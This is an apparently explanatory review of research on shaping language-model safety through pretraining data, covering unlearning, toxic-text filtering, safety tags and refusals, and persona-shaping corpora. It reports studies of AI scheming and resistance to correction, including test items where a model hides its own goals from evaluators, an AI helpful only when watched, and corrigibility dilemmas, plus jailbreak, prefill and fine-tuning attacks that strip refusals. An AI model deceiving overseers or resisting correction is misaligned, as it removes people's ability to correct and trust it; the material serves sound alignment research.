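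Kaleem checked several such tests on models where the answer was known. He taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birthplaces of invented people. For comparison, he trained other copies that never saw some of these facts. He also made other copies suppress the same facts by applying unlearning only to their upper layers. The lower layers of these copies still encoded the birthplaces, although the models rarely gave them as answers.

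He scored each test by how well it separated the suppressed models from the ones that had never learned the facts. A score of 0.5 means the test did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.51 to 0.58 |
| Linear probes, the logit lens, and fine-tuning on half of the facts | 0.65 to 1.00 |

The models' answers were nearly useless for distinguishing suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge, while the other tests worked. However, those tests gave conflicting results when Kaleem applied them to models that had gone through ordinary unlearning in all layers. Linear probes found no more trace of the facts than in a model that had never learned them, yet fine-tuning on half of the facts brought back more of the other half than it did in the never-taught model. A probe that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of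 absence, because the model may have kept the knowledge in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

The probability of the right answer was a simpler and more consistent signal. A model that never learned where someone was born should not give the true city an unusually low probability, but unlearning often pushes that city far below the alternatives. In GPT-2, the average log-probability of the right answer was −9 for the never-taught model and between −28 and −46 for the unlearned ones. Some of this drop came from general damage, since unlearning also lowered the probabilities for people the models had never been trained on, but the probabilities for the unlearned facts fell further in every case.

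A model's features show similar signs. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined "known" features, which are active when a model recognises a name, and "unknown" features, which are active when it doesn't. Some common unlearning methods weakened the "known" features without strengthening the "unknown" ones, so the model still seemed to recognise the name. If filtering prevents the knowledge from forming, the "unknown" features should activate as they do for any unfamiliar name.

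These checks come from studies of unlearning. There is much less internal evidence about models with filtered pretraining data, and it doesn't show a complete absence:

- Rathi and Radford found that a linear probe could separate medical from other words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. It did worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models therefore still represented whether a word was medical, but distinguished less well between branches of medicine.
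- Maiwald and colleagues used the models' attention weights to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the precision of these predictions by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model. The information had become less accurate, but much of it was presumably still available from patterns that viruses share with other proteins.
- Scale AI and several partners warn that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biological models whose developers filtered the training data, and that common techniques can recover it.

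O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have barely studied the mechanisms behind their result. The filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning on Wikipedia text strongly suggests that they were not just suppressing the facts, but nobody has shown which computation is missing. Filtering may not remove any computation. A model could recall facts about pathogens with the same attention heads and feed-forward blocks it uses to recall facts about bread, and filtering might only leave those parts with no pathogen facts to retrieve.

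That would also help explain why relearning can take little training, since fine-tuning would only have to supply facts to a mechanism that already works. To test this, researchers could find the components an unfiltered model uses to recall a dangerous fact and disable the corresponding components in a filtered model as it relearns the fact. They could then check whether it still succeeds. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so others could run this experiment without pretraining new ones.

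## Should harmful text be removed, kept or rewritten?

Developers filter out facts about pathogens so that the model won't learn them. Toxic language is different because a model has to recognise an insult to avoid writing one or to help moderate a forum. A model that has seen little toxic text will probably write less of it, but it may also lack a clear internal concept of toxicity, and later training would then have nothing precise to act on.

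Some small-scale evidence supports removal. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39% of the sentences in a small corpus were toxic or hateful. Removing them clearly reduced the trained model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone doesn't explain the effect. When a larger model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias barely fell, perhaps because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases. Rewriting worked better in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which measured toxicity instead of bias and reports a large reduction with almost no loss on other tasks.

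Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue instead for keeping toxic text in pretraining data. They cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering most kinds of question. They also cite evidence that post-training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic text without removing it. They reason that if the mechanism will be there anyway, developers might do better to give the model a clear concept of toxicity that post-training can suppress.

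### Rare features and entanglement

Their argument starts from superposition, because when features have overlapping directions, steering along one also disturbs the others. Li, Chen and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. The formula takes the absolute value because opposite directions also interfere.

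For example, three features in a two-dimensional layer could have the following arrangements.

| Angles of the three directions | Entanglement of A | Entanglement of B | Entanglement of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 120°, 240° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0°, 80°, 100° | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In the second arrangement, a researcher could steer A with few side effects, but B and C would be almost impossible to separate. Disentangling one feature in a crowded layer can therefore make others more entangled.

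With N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature can never have a value below

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

The researchers tested how a feature's frequency affects its entanglement in a toy transformer with four layers and four dimensions. Its training data came from three random processes, each able to generate four distinct sequences of the same four symbols. Treating each sequence as a feature gives 12 features in 4 dimensions, for which the formula's lower bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

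The researchers then made one of the three processes rarer than the others and trained ten models at each level of rarity. The rare sequences were more entangled than the common ones. As the researchers added more rare sequences, the entanglement fell sharply until it was close to the other features' average of about 0.8, which was still far above the lower bound.

Toxicity in a filtered corpus may be like the rare process. If so, the direction for toxicity would overlap with the directions for more common concepts, and steering strongly against it would damage unrelated abilities.

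### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

To test this on language models, Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with the OLMo-1B architecture on a mix of C4 (a filtered collection of web pages) and posts from 4chan (an anonymous forum known for abusive language). They kept C4 fixed at about 20 billion tokens and raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models with different random seeds at each step.

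They first trained a probe on each attention head to tell toxic from harmless sentences. Average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none. The 4chan model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters more for steering because the method acts only on the best heads. They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 11 were toxic in the 4chan model, compared with 6 in the clean one.

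Next they steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 heads. They used an automatic tool to rate the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, and measured the loss on ordinary web text to see how much the steering damaged the models. The table gives the results for prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean corpus | Loss, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
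|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before any treatment, but after weak steering it was less than half as toxic as the clean model, at nearly the same loss.

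Comparing the models at equal steering strength is misleading at the medium and strong settings, where steering damages the 4chan model more. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since these lead to similar losses. In that comparison, the 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but its advantage disappears on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3). On those prompts, the 4chan model does better only with gentler steering.

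Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan data increased to 10%. Beyond that, toxicity rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced steering with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 38.9 with no 4chan data to 26.9 at 15%, then rose to 29.3 at 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers also followed this pattern, but its best result was less than two points better than with the clean corpus.

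The experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues is too narrow to settle whether developers should filter toxic text, although they say their results answer the question definitively. It covers one concept in one small model with two seeds per condition, and the researchers chose the 10% share using the same test they then used to report the benefit.

4chan is also an imperfect stand-in for toxicity. Its posts differ from C4 in their slang, subjects and conversational form, and adding them gave the model more training text overall. The researchers could have checked for these effects by adding the same amount of text from a civil forum. The posts' style probably doesn't explain the probe results, since the test sentences came from a language model, not a forum, but it could have affected how well steering worked.

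They also did not measure entanglement in the language models, where the number of features is unknown. Higher probe accuracy is consistent with toxicity becoming less entangled, but accuracy could also rise because the activations carry a stronger signal, even if toxicity is just as entangled as before. They compared probes only at 0% and 25%, so their results don't show whether probe accuracy peaks at 10%, as the effect of steering does.

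Even if the result holds up, it mostly helps developers who control how people run the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can turn off the steering and would then have a more toxic model than one trained on clean text.

### Rewriting, refusals and tags

Maini and colleagues took a middle course between removing harmful text and keeping it. Their safety pretraining combined filtering with rewritten pages, refusals, moral education articles and warning tags. They added these one at a time, in models with 1.7 billion parameters, to measure what each contributed.

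Ordinary safety training after pretraining made all the models refuse nearly every harmful request, which hid the differences between them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and then repeated the requests. Such fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even though the problems are harmless.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
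| Only pages with a harmfulness score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education articles | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. They also say moral education brought the largest gain, but by their own figures it brought the smallest gain of the four additions. The moral education articles might have helped more if they had been added before the refusals.

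The table doesn't show that removing the harmful originals was necessary. Testing this would require training another model on the unfiltered pages together with the refusals and articles. If that model did as well, the benefit would come from the added text alone.

Tagging puts some harmful text back into the training data. The researchers inserted the tags at random into 5% of the positions in harmful passages. SafeBeam, the search procedure that uses the tags, compares several possible continuations at each step of generation. It discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next and keeps the most probable of the rest. The last drop in the table may therefore be largely due to how the model generates text. But it also depends on having the tags in pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics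 fine-tuning.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of a corpus and found that models trained on the filtered text learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This is a counterexample to the idea that a model must read harmful text to learn to refuse it. The filtered models could still tell medical words from others, as the previous section described, and that may be enough for refusal. Toxicity may be harder to recognise without examples, because it depends more on how a sentence uses words than on its subject.

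### When to introduce safety data

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by largely the same team, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Three models received the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, with only safe pages before that point. A fourth trained on safe pages throughout. The first version of the paper favoured introducing the other material early. According to the revised version, from February 2026, the best time depends on how the model generates text.

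| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Against optimised jailbreak prompts | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe straight after pretraining, which agrees with the result for filtering in the earlier experiment. It also scored lower on a trivia test, at 6.0% compared with 12.7% for the model whose training included the rewritten pages from the start. This fits the team's argument that rewriting preserves information that filtering throws away.

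SafeBeam works better when the safety data starts early because the model has longer to associate the tag with harmful text. It is less clear why a delay helps with ordinary sampling, though the team suggests that a model may become more robust if it trains on general text first. But a later start also means fewer rewritten pages and refusals, so the experiment varies the amount of safety data as well as its timing. To separate the two, the team would have to give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only when they appear.

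The team also trained probes to separate safe from harmful web pages using each model's final-layer activations. The probes worked best when the data included tags from the beginning. Starting early made only a slight difference without tags. A tag labels harmful text directly, so learning to predict it should encourage the model to represent harmfulness.

### Harmful answers from harmless facts

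A model may learn something harmful even from a corpus with no harmful text. To test this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of invented drug effects. The corpus is allowed to include text that starts with a drug and lists heart failure as an effect, since patients need to know about side effects. Only text that starts with heart failure and names a drug that causes it is forbidden, because that would help a poisoner.

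They trained 135-million-parameter models on several versions of this corpus, then taught the models to refuse the forbidden questions. To get around the refusals, they either wrote the start of the model's answer or fine-tuned the model on harmless data.

| Change to the corpus | Attacks that succeeded by starting the answer | Attacks that succeeded after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the forbidden text | 30.6% | 43.2% |
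| Rewrite it with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove it and add regular safety judgements | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model's training data contained no forbidden sentences, so the model must have derived the answers by reversing permitted sentences. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome stopped nearly all the attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

The team's own method adds a judgement after each short stretch of text in the corpus, stating whether that stretch is safe. The model learns to produce these judgements about its own text and can then stop when it labels that text unsafe. The tags used by Maini and colleagues instead appear at random positions and may come before the harmful words.

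The method also worked in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on real web text. Adding the judgements in pretraining as well as post-training raised the share of unsafe answers the model recognised from 80% to 91%. After the team fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, only 7% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with more than 75% for Maini and colleagues' released model. However, the 7% result depends on the developer being able to mix a few safety examples into the attacker's data and make the model begin each answer with a verdict. Without those two protections, 79.5% of harmful requests succeeded. This method therefore has much the same weakness as steering when a model's weights are public.

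### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Both the 4chan experiment and the timing study treat better probe accuracy as a sign that the model has a better concept of harm. But better probe accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee safer behaviour. In the timing study, the probes separated safe from harmful pages best in the model with safety data from the start, while the models that were safest under ordinary sampling got that data later.

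A probe may also respond to something simpler than the concept, such as words that tend to appear in harmful text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, guard against this with a control task in which each word gets a random label. A probe that does well on the random labels must be memorising words, so they subtract that score from the score on the real task. Neither the 4chan experiment nor the timing study reports such a control.

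Even a probe that detects the right concept may rely on information that the model doesn't use. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B with prompts such as a neutral report that quotes an abusive message. They traced which features raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the model's next token, then removed different groups of features.

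| Features removed | Toxicity score | Prompts where the next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those that affect only the probe | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those that affect only the next token | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those that affect both | 36.5 | 38% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses different machinery to recognise toxicity than to produce its output. But the results in the second and third rows are partly due to how they chose the features, since a feature that the tracing had not linked to the next token was unlikely to change it. The last row suggests that the two sets of machinery overlap. The test also covered only one token, so it might have missed concepts that affect only later parts of an answer, or whether the model refuses.

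The 4chan experiment showed that developers could make the text less toxic by steering the model with the toxicity direction, but it didn't show that the model uses this direction to avoid toxicity by itself. Without steering, the model that seemed to have the clearer concept of toxicity wrote the more toxic text.

A more decisive test would compare models that differ only in their pretraining text and have had the same safety training.

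1. Find a toxicity direction in each model, using toxic and harmless sentences that share most of their words, and check it against a control task.
2. Remove that direction while the model answers requests for abusive text. If the model uses the concept to refuse, it should start to comply, while removing a random direction of the same size should make little difference.
3. Add the direction while the model answers harmless requests, and see whether it begins to refuse them.
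4. Repeat the first three steps on all the models and compare the size of the effects.

If toxic text in pretraining gives a model a concept of toxicity that safety training can build on, removing the toxicity direction from the model's activations should weaken refusals more in the model trained on C4 and 4chan than in the one trained only on C4. If refusals weaken equally in both, the 4chan text made toxicity easier for researchers to detect in the activations but didn't make the model rely on that direction more.

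## Can the corpus shape the character of the assistant?

Besides refusing abusive requests, developers want an assistant to tell the truth when a lie would be easier and to accept being switched off. Post-training can't cover every situation where such traits matter, so some researchers have tried to shape the assistant's character during pretraining, by changing the text about AI systems in the corpus or by adding text in the voice of the assistant they want.

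### The persona selection model

A *persona* is a consistent set of traits and values that a model can simulate as the source of a text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a language model many personas, and that post-training picks one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. This hypothesis is called the persona selection model.

The argument starts from next-token prediction. Suppose that, in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To predict the next sentence well, a model needs to represent that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this. The corpus is full of such people and characters, including real and fictional AIs. In post-training, the model has to predict an assistant's answers to a user, and an easy way to do this is to reuse what it learned in pretraining about characters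 who would answer like that.

A strict version of the hypothesis treats the post-training answers as evidence about which persona is speaking. For two personas A and B, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{answers})}{P(B \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid A)}{P(\text{answers} \mid B)}$$

Pretraining determines the ratio P(A)/P(B). Suppose A is a sincerely helpful AI, B is an AI that is helpful only while it thinks people are watching, and the corpus makes A twice as likely as B. If both would give the polite answers in the post-training data, the last ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 2 to 1 however many such answers the developers add. If the corpus made A twenty times as likely, the odds would stay at 20 to 1. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained models have a few features that base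 models lack.

The hypothesis predicts that text that only describes AIs can change how an assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. Fiction may have a similar effect. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

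Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding good AI role models to the corpus. They think this matters most for traits that human characters rarely have, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory or being modified.

### Rival accounts of what controls the assistant

Shaping the persona is enough only if the persona controls the assistant's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities.

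| View | What controls behaviour | Would a good persona be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The persona, which the network simulates neutrally | Yes |
| Router | The persona, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between personas | Not always |
| Shoggoth (a fictional monster) | Goals of the network's own, with the persona as a mask | No |

To illustrate the router, they imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. If post-training rewards the network for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to simulate Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither persona would be lying, but the system as a whole would mislead its users. They also consider that a network might simulate a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt, so the danger would come from the plot rather than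 the assistant's present character. They don't think current evidence favours any of these views by much.

The LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* raised another possibility, taken from the scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, post-training first gives the model a helpful identity, but heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks then distorts it until it no longer resembles any persona in the corpus. If so, the corpus would determine only the assistant's initial character.

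A critic in the same discussion objected that the hypothesis could explain almost any result. Models trained to write insecure code became broadly malicious, which supporters can explain by saying that insecure code suggests a malicious author. Had the models stayed harmless, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless people. A co-author of the post replied that the code in that experiment looked deliberately harmful, and also cited models trained to use nineteenth-century bird names, which then claimed that the United States has 38 states. The critic admitted that the opposite result would have been harder to explain in the bird-name case, but still wanted predictions made in advance. One way to test such predictions is to change a corpus and measure the effect on the assistant.

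### Adding text about good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They compared four corpora:

- the ordinary corpus;
- the same corpus without most text about AI, which they removed with a list of terms that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data;
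- the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly;
- the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents in which AIs behave well.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens and took the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and so on.

To test the models, the team used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad option. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

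| Corpus | Misaligned answers, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding text about good AIs had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions, while adding text about bad AIs did not change the results on those questions. The evidence that text about bad AIs makes a model worse therefore comes mostly from removing text about AI, which also removes neutral and favourable text.

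All the models then went through the same post-training on example conversations and preferences. The table shows their scores on the covered scenarios, along with scores for additional models that received the synthetic documents only late in training. The scores after post-training are for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text added | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
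|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 34% |
| Good AIs | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good AIs | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good AIs | Last billion tokens | 1% | 9% |
| Bad AIs | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AIs | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad AIs | Last billion tokens | 74% | 43% |

The benefit of training on documents about good AIs persisted through post-training. It hardly depended on when the models saw the documents, even though those that saw them late got only about a tenth as many. A developer could therefore train an existing base model on such documents instead of training a new one from scratch.

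Adding text about bad AIs late made the assistant worse than the ordinary one, as the persona selection model predicts. Surprisingly, including such text throughout pretraining made the assistant better than the ordinary one. Marks and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that text about malign AIs produces a more malign assistant, but in the February 2026 version that is true only for text added late.

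Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress, much as 4chan text seemed to make toxicity easier to steer away. But post-training can't be the whole explanation, because this model's score had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while the share of bad examples in its training data was unchanged. The team has no clear explanation for this early drop.

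The added text lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45% when good AIs appeared throughout, and to 47% when they appeared late. The size of the safety benefit depends on the baseline, and the ordinary model is a fairly weak one. Olmo 3 7B, which was trained without these documents, picked the bad option only 13% of the time with the same instruction. Each version had only one training run.

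### Did the models learn a character or the answers?

Early readers of the work suspected that the good documents helped mainly because they resembled the test. The documents describe an AI in nearly the same situation as a test question and explain why it chose the good option. The textbook questions guard against memorised scenarios, but they cover the same topics, such as deception and power-seeking, in the same two-option format.

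The team's own results with fiction strengthen this suspicion. In one version, they rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories did much worse than the synthetic documents, though they should have helped a lot if a model needed only good role models. The team replied to readers that stories are mostly plot and scenery, with perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of the AI's behavior as the synthetic documents. That may be true, but the team also acknowledges in the paper that resemblance to the test may be the main cause.

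Other tests also suggest a narrow effect. The good documents barely changed the models' scores on broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. The documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy before post-training, but post-training removed most of the differences. They also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful.

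Readers also questioned the removal of text about AI. A model that has never read about cheating on a training task may cheat less often at first. But if it does cheat and training rewards the cheating, the model may not know that people would regard this as a flaw in the task, and may draw broader and worse lessons. The team agreed that developers shouldn't filter out such text, and added that a model without it would also be worse at helping with alignment research or advising policymakers.

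The most basic objection was that the method might remove early warning signs and leave the real danger in place. A capable agent with almost any goal could see an advantage in gaining power, whether or not it had read stories about AIs that do so. Two-option questions to a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't show whether the objection is right. Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak for tests with tools and long tasks, so their scores measure which answers a model tends to pick, not what it would carry out.

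### Writing in the assistant's own voice

Tice and colleagues' documents describe AIs from the outside. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead wrote the assistant's own thoughts into the corpus.

1. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, privacy and manipulation.
2. They chose about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Half of this text, by tokens, had been flagged as harmful by the classifier from Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining, and the rest was a random sample of harmless text.
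3. At a random point in each document, a language model added a reflection of about 53 tokens. It comments on the preceding text in the first person and cites relevant articles of the constitution.
4. A special marker before each reflection signals the change of speaker. The same marker later introduces the assistant's answers in post-training.

The model can't attend to the reflection when it predicts the rest of the document, so it learns to predict the original text as usual and to produce the persona's thoughts after the marker. The reflections add only 0.55% to the training tokens. Many of them comment on fairly innocent text because the classifier often flagged harmless documents. When the team rechecked 975 documents with the highest harmfulness score, 61% were benign.

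The team trained five versions of each model: one on ordinary text, one that didn't learn from the harmful documents, one with reflections from the first token ("token zero"), one with the same reflections only in midtraining, and one with both. All five had the same post-training, with 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's answers also followed the constitution.

They tested the models on questions about the constitution, attempts to extract harmful answers, and moral dilemmas for AIs. In one dilemma, an AI finds that the trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated. It can report this or conceal it so that patients keep getting the drug. Concealing it counts as risky because it is deceptive. The reflections never targeted these dilemmas. Many of the benchmark's original risk labels were wrong, so the team used only those that passed a new check.

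The table shows how many percentage points better the token-zero model did than two of the others.

| Test and comparison | 1.7B parameters, 100B tokens | 3B parameters, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AI-risk dilemmas, against midtraining only | about 4 | about 19 |
| AI-risk dilemmas, against ordinary text | about 2 | about 18 |
| Hard constitution questions, against midtraining only | about 7 | about 14 |
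| Hard constitution questions, against ordinary text | about 6 | about 18 |

At the larger scale, adding reflections only in midtraining did not improve results on the dilemmas. The models trained with reflections from token zero also ranked truthfulness and justice as their top values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage of starting early grows with scale. But they tested only two sizes, which differ in both parameters and training tokens, and didn't repeat any run with another random seed. On the dilemmas, the five smaller models scored within about four points of each other, so the results show an effect that appeared at the larger scale rather than a steady trend.

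In one exception that matters for safety, the model trained on ordinary text did best on dilemmas about corrigibility, where the bad choice is to resist human changes to the AI's behaviour. A persona with firmer values may be less willing to let people change them, although the result could also be specific to this constitution or due to chance.

Every version trained with reflections was better than the versions without them at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Early reflections weren't necessary, since adding them only in midtraining worked at least as well as including them from the start of training. The improvement didn't come from refusing harmless requests more often.

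### Persona binding

Pretraining on the reflections made little visible difference before post-training. The larger token-zero model answered 52.1% of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the dilemmas, its advantage was also 2.8 points. Post-training increased the gaps to 11.5 points on the constitution questions and 18.2 points on the dilemmas.

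In what Minder and colleagues call *persona binding*, post-training attaches the assistant to a persona that already exists in the model. The tests before post-training used plain text without the special marker, so they may not have elicited the persona at all. With the marker, the models might have differed more.

Binding depends on the post-training data. When the team kept the same user prompts but replaced the constitution-based answers with the original ones from public datasets, most of the token-zero advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. Attack success against the model with reflections in both stages rose from 12% to 39%. Using the special marker in post-training mattered much less than using the constitution-based answers. A developer who added the reflections to pretraining and then used standard post-training data would lose much of the benefit.

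To check what carries over from pretraining, the team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The token-zero model still cited the missing article in suitable conversations, at 21% of its usual rate on average. The ordinary model never cited it, because it had never seen the article. So the assistant can use something it learned only through the reflections, though citing an article is very different from acting on it.

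The team also trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them got worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but the token-zero models stayed ahead. In every version, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples prevented this rise. Neither this team nor Tice and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the personas would persist through it. Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training at the leading laboratories.

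### Why the two experiments disagree about timing

Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from text added at the end, while Minder and colleagues had to add theirs from the beginning to change the models' values. The tests may explain much of the difference. Tice and colleagues' documents closely match the test questions, so a model could quickly learn, at any stage of training, which option an AI is supposed to choose. Minder and colleagues' reflections comment on web pages, so a model has to generalise much further to apply them to a dilemma about a drug trial. If early training mainly helps with this kind of generalisation, both results could be right.

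The training schedules also differ. In Minder and colleagues' midtraining stage, the learning rate fell steadily to zero, so the later reflections changed the parameters less. The stage also had one document per sequence instead of several packed together, and took nearly three times as many steps as the stage it replaced. The comparison therefore doesn't completely isolate timing, even though the reflections were identical. Tice and colleagues' comparison doesn't either, because their early and late models saw very different amounts of synthetic text.

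*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found that the best time to introduce safety interventions also depended on how the model generated text, so there may be no single best time for refusals, jailbreaks and values.

The two experiments agree more closely on filtering, which worked less well than good examples in both. Removing text about AI helped Tice and colleagues' models, but much less than adding good examples did. Doing both brought little further benefit after post-training, with 7% misaligned answers compared with 9% for good examples alone. Minder and colleagues instead filtered out harmful documents on any subject, which gave no comparable improvement on the dilemmas or the constitution.

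### Is there a persona inside the model?

The experiments show that a corpus can change which answers an assistant picks. The persona selection model makes the stronger claim that the network produces the assistant's behaviour using representations of characters from pretraining. The post on *the persona selection model* leaves open what exactly a persona is and how a network implements one.

Some internal evidence comes from other models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in activation space that tracks how much a model is acting as its usual assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. Steering a model away from the assistant end can make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant, and keeping its activations within a fixed range along the direction makes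 its behaviour more stable. This fits the idea that post-training selects a character from those already present. But the evidence comes from comparing models before and after post-training, so it doesn't show that a different corpus would have produced a different assistant. Marks and colleagues also warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make researchers more likely to find evidence for the idea.

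Tice and colleagues leave the analysis of their models' activations to future work. Minder and colleagues did one experiment of this kind, in which they removed each model's refusal direction from its weights. Refusals broke down in every version, and fell most in those with reflections. The token-zero models still stayed ahead on the dilemmas and the constitution. Their choices must therefore depend at least partly on something other than the refusal direction, but the experiment doesn't identify what it is.

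Several explanations would account for the results without a change of persona:

- **Answer patterns.** The models may have learned to prefer options that mention honesty, oversight or consent. Both teams scored choices between written options, which such a habit would improve.
- **Resemblance to the test.** Tice and colleagues' models may have learned what AIs do in particular scenarios without acquiring any general disposition.
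- **Practice.** The same language model wrote Minder and colleagues' reflections and their post-training answers. A model that had already practised this style might simply learn more from the post-training data, which would explain why the gap appears only afterwards and only with matching answers.

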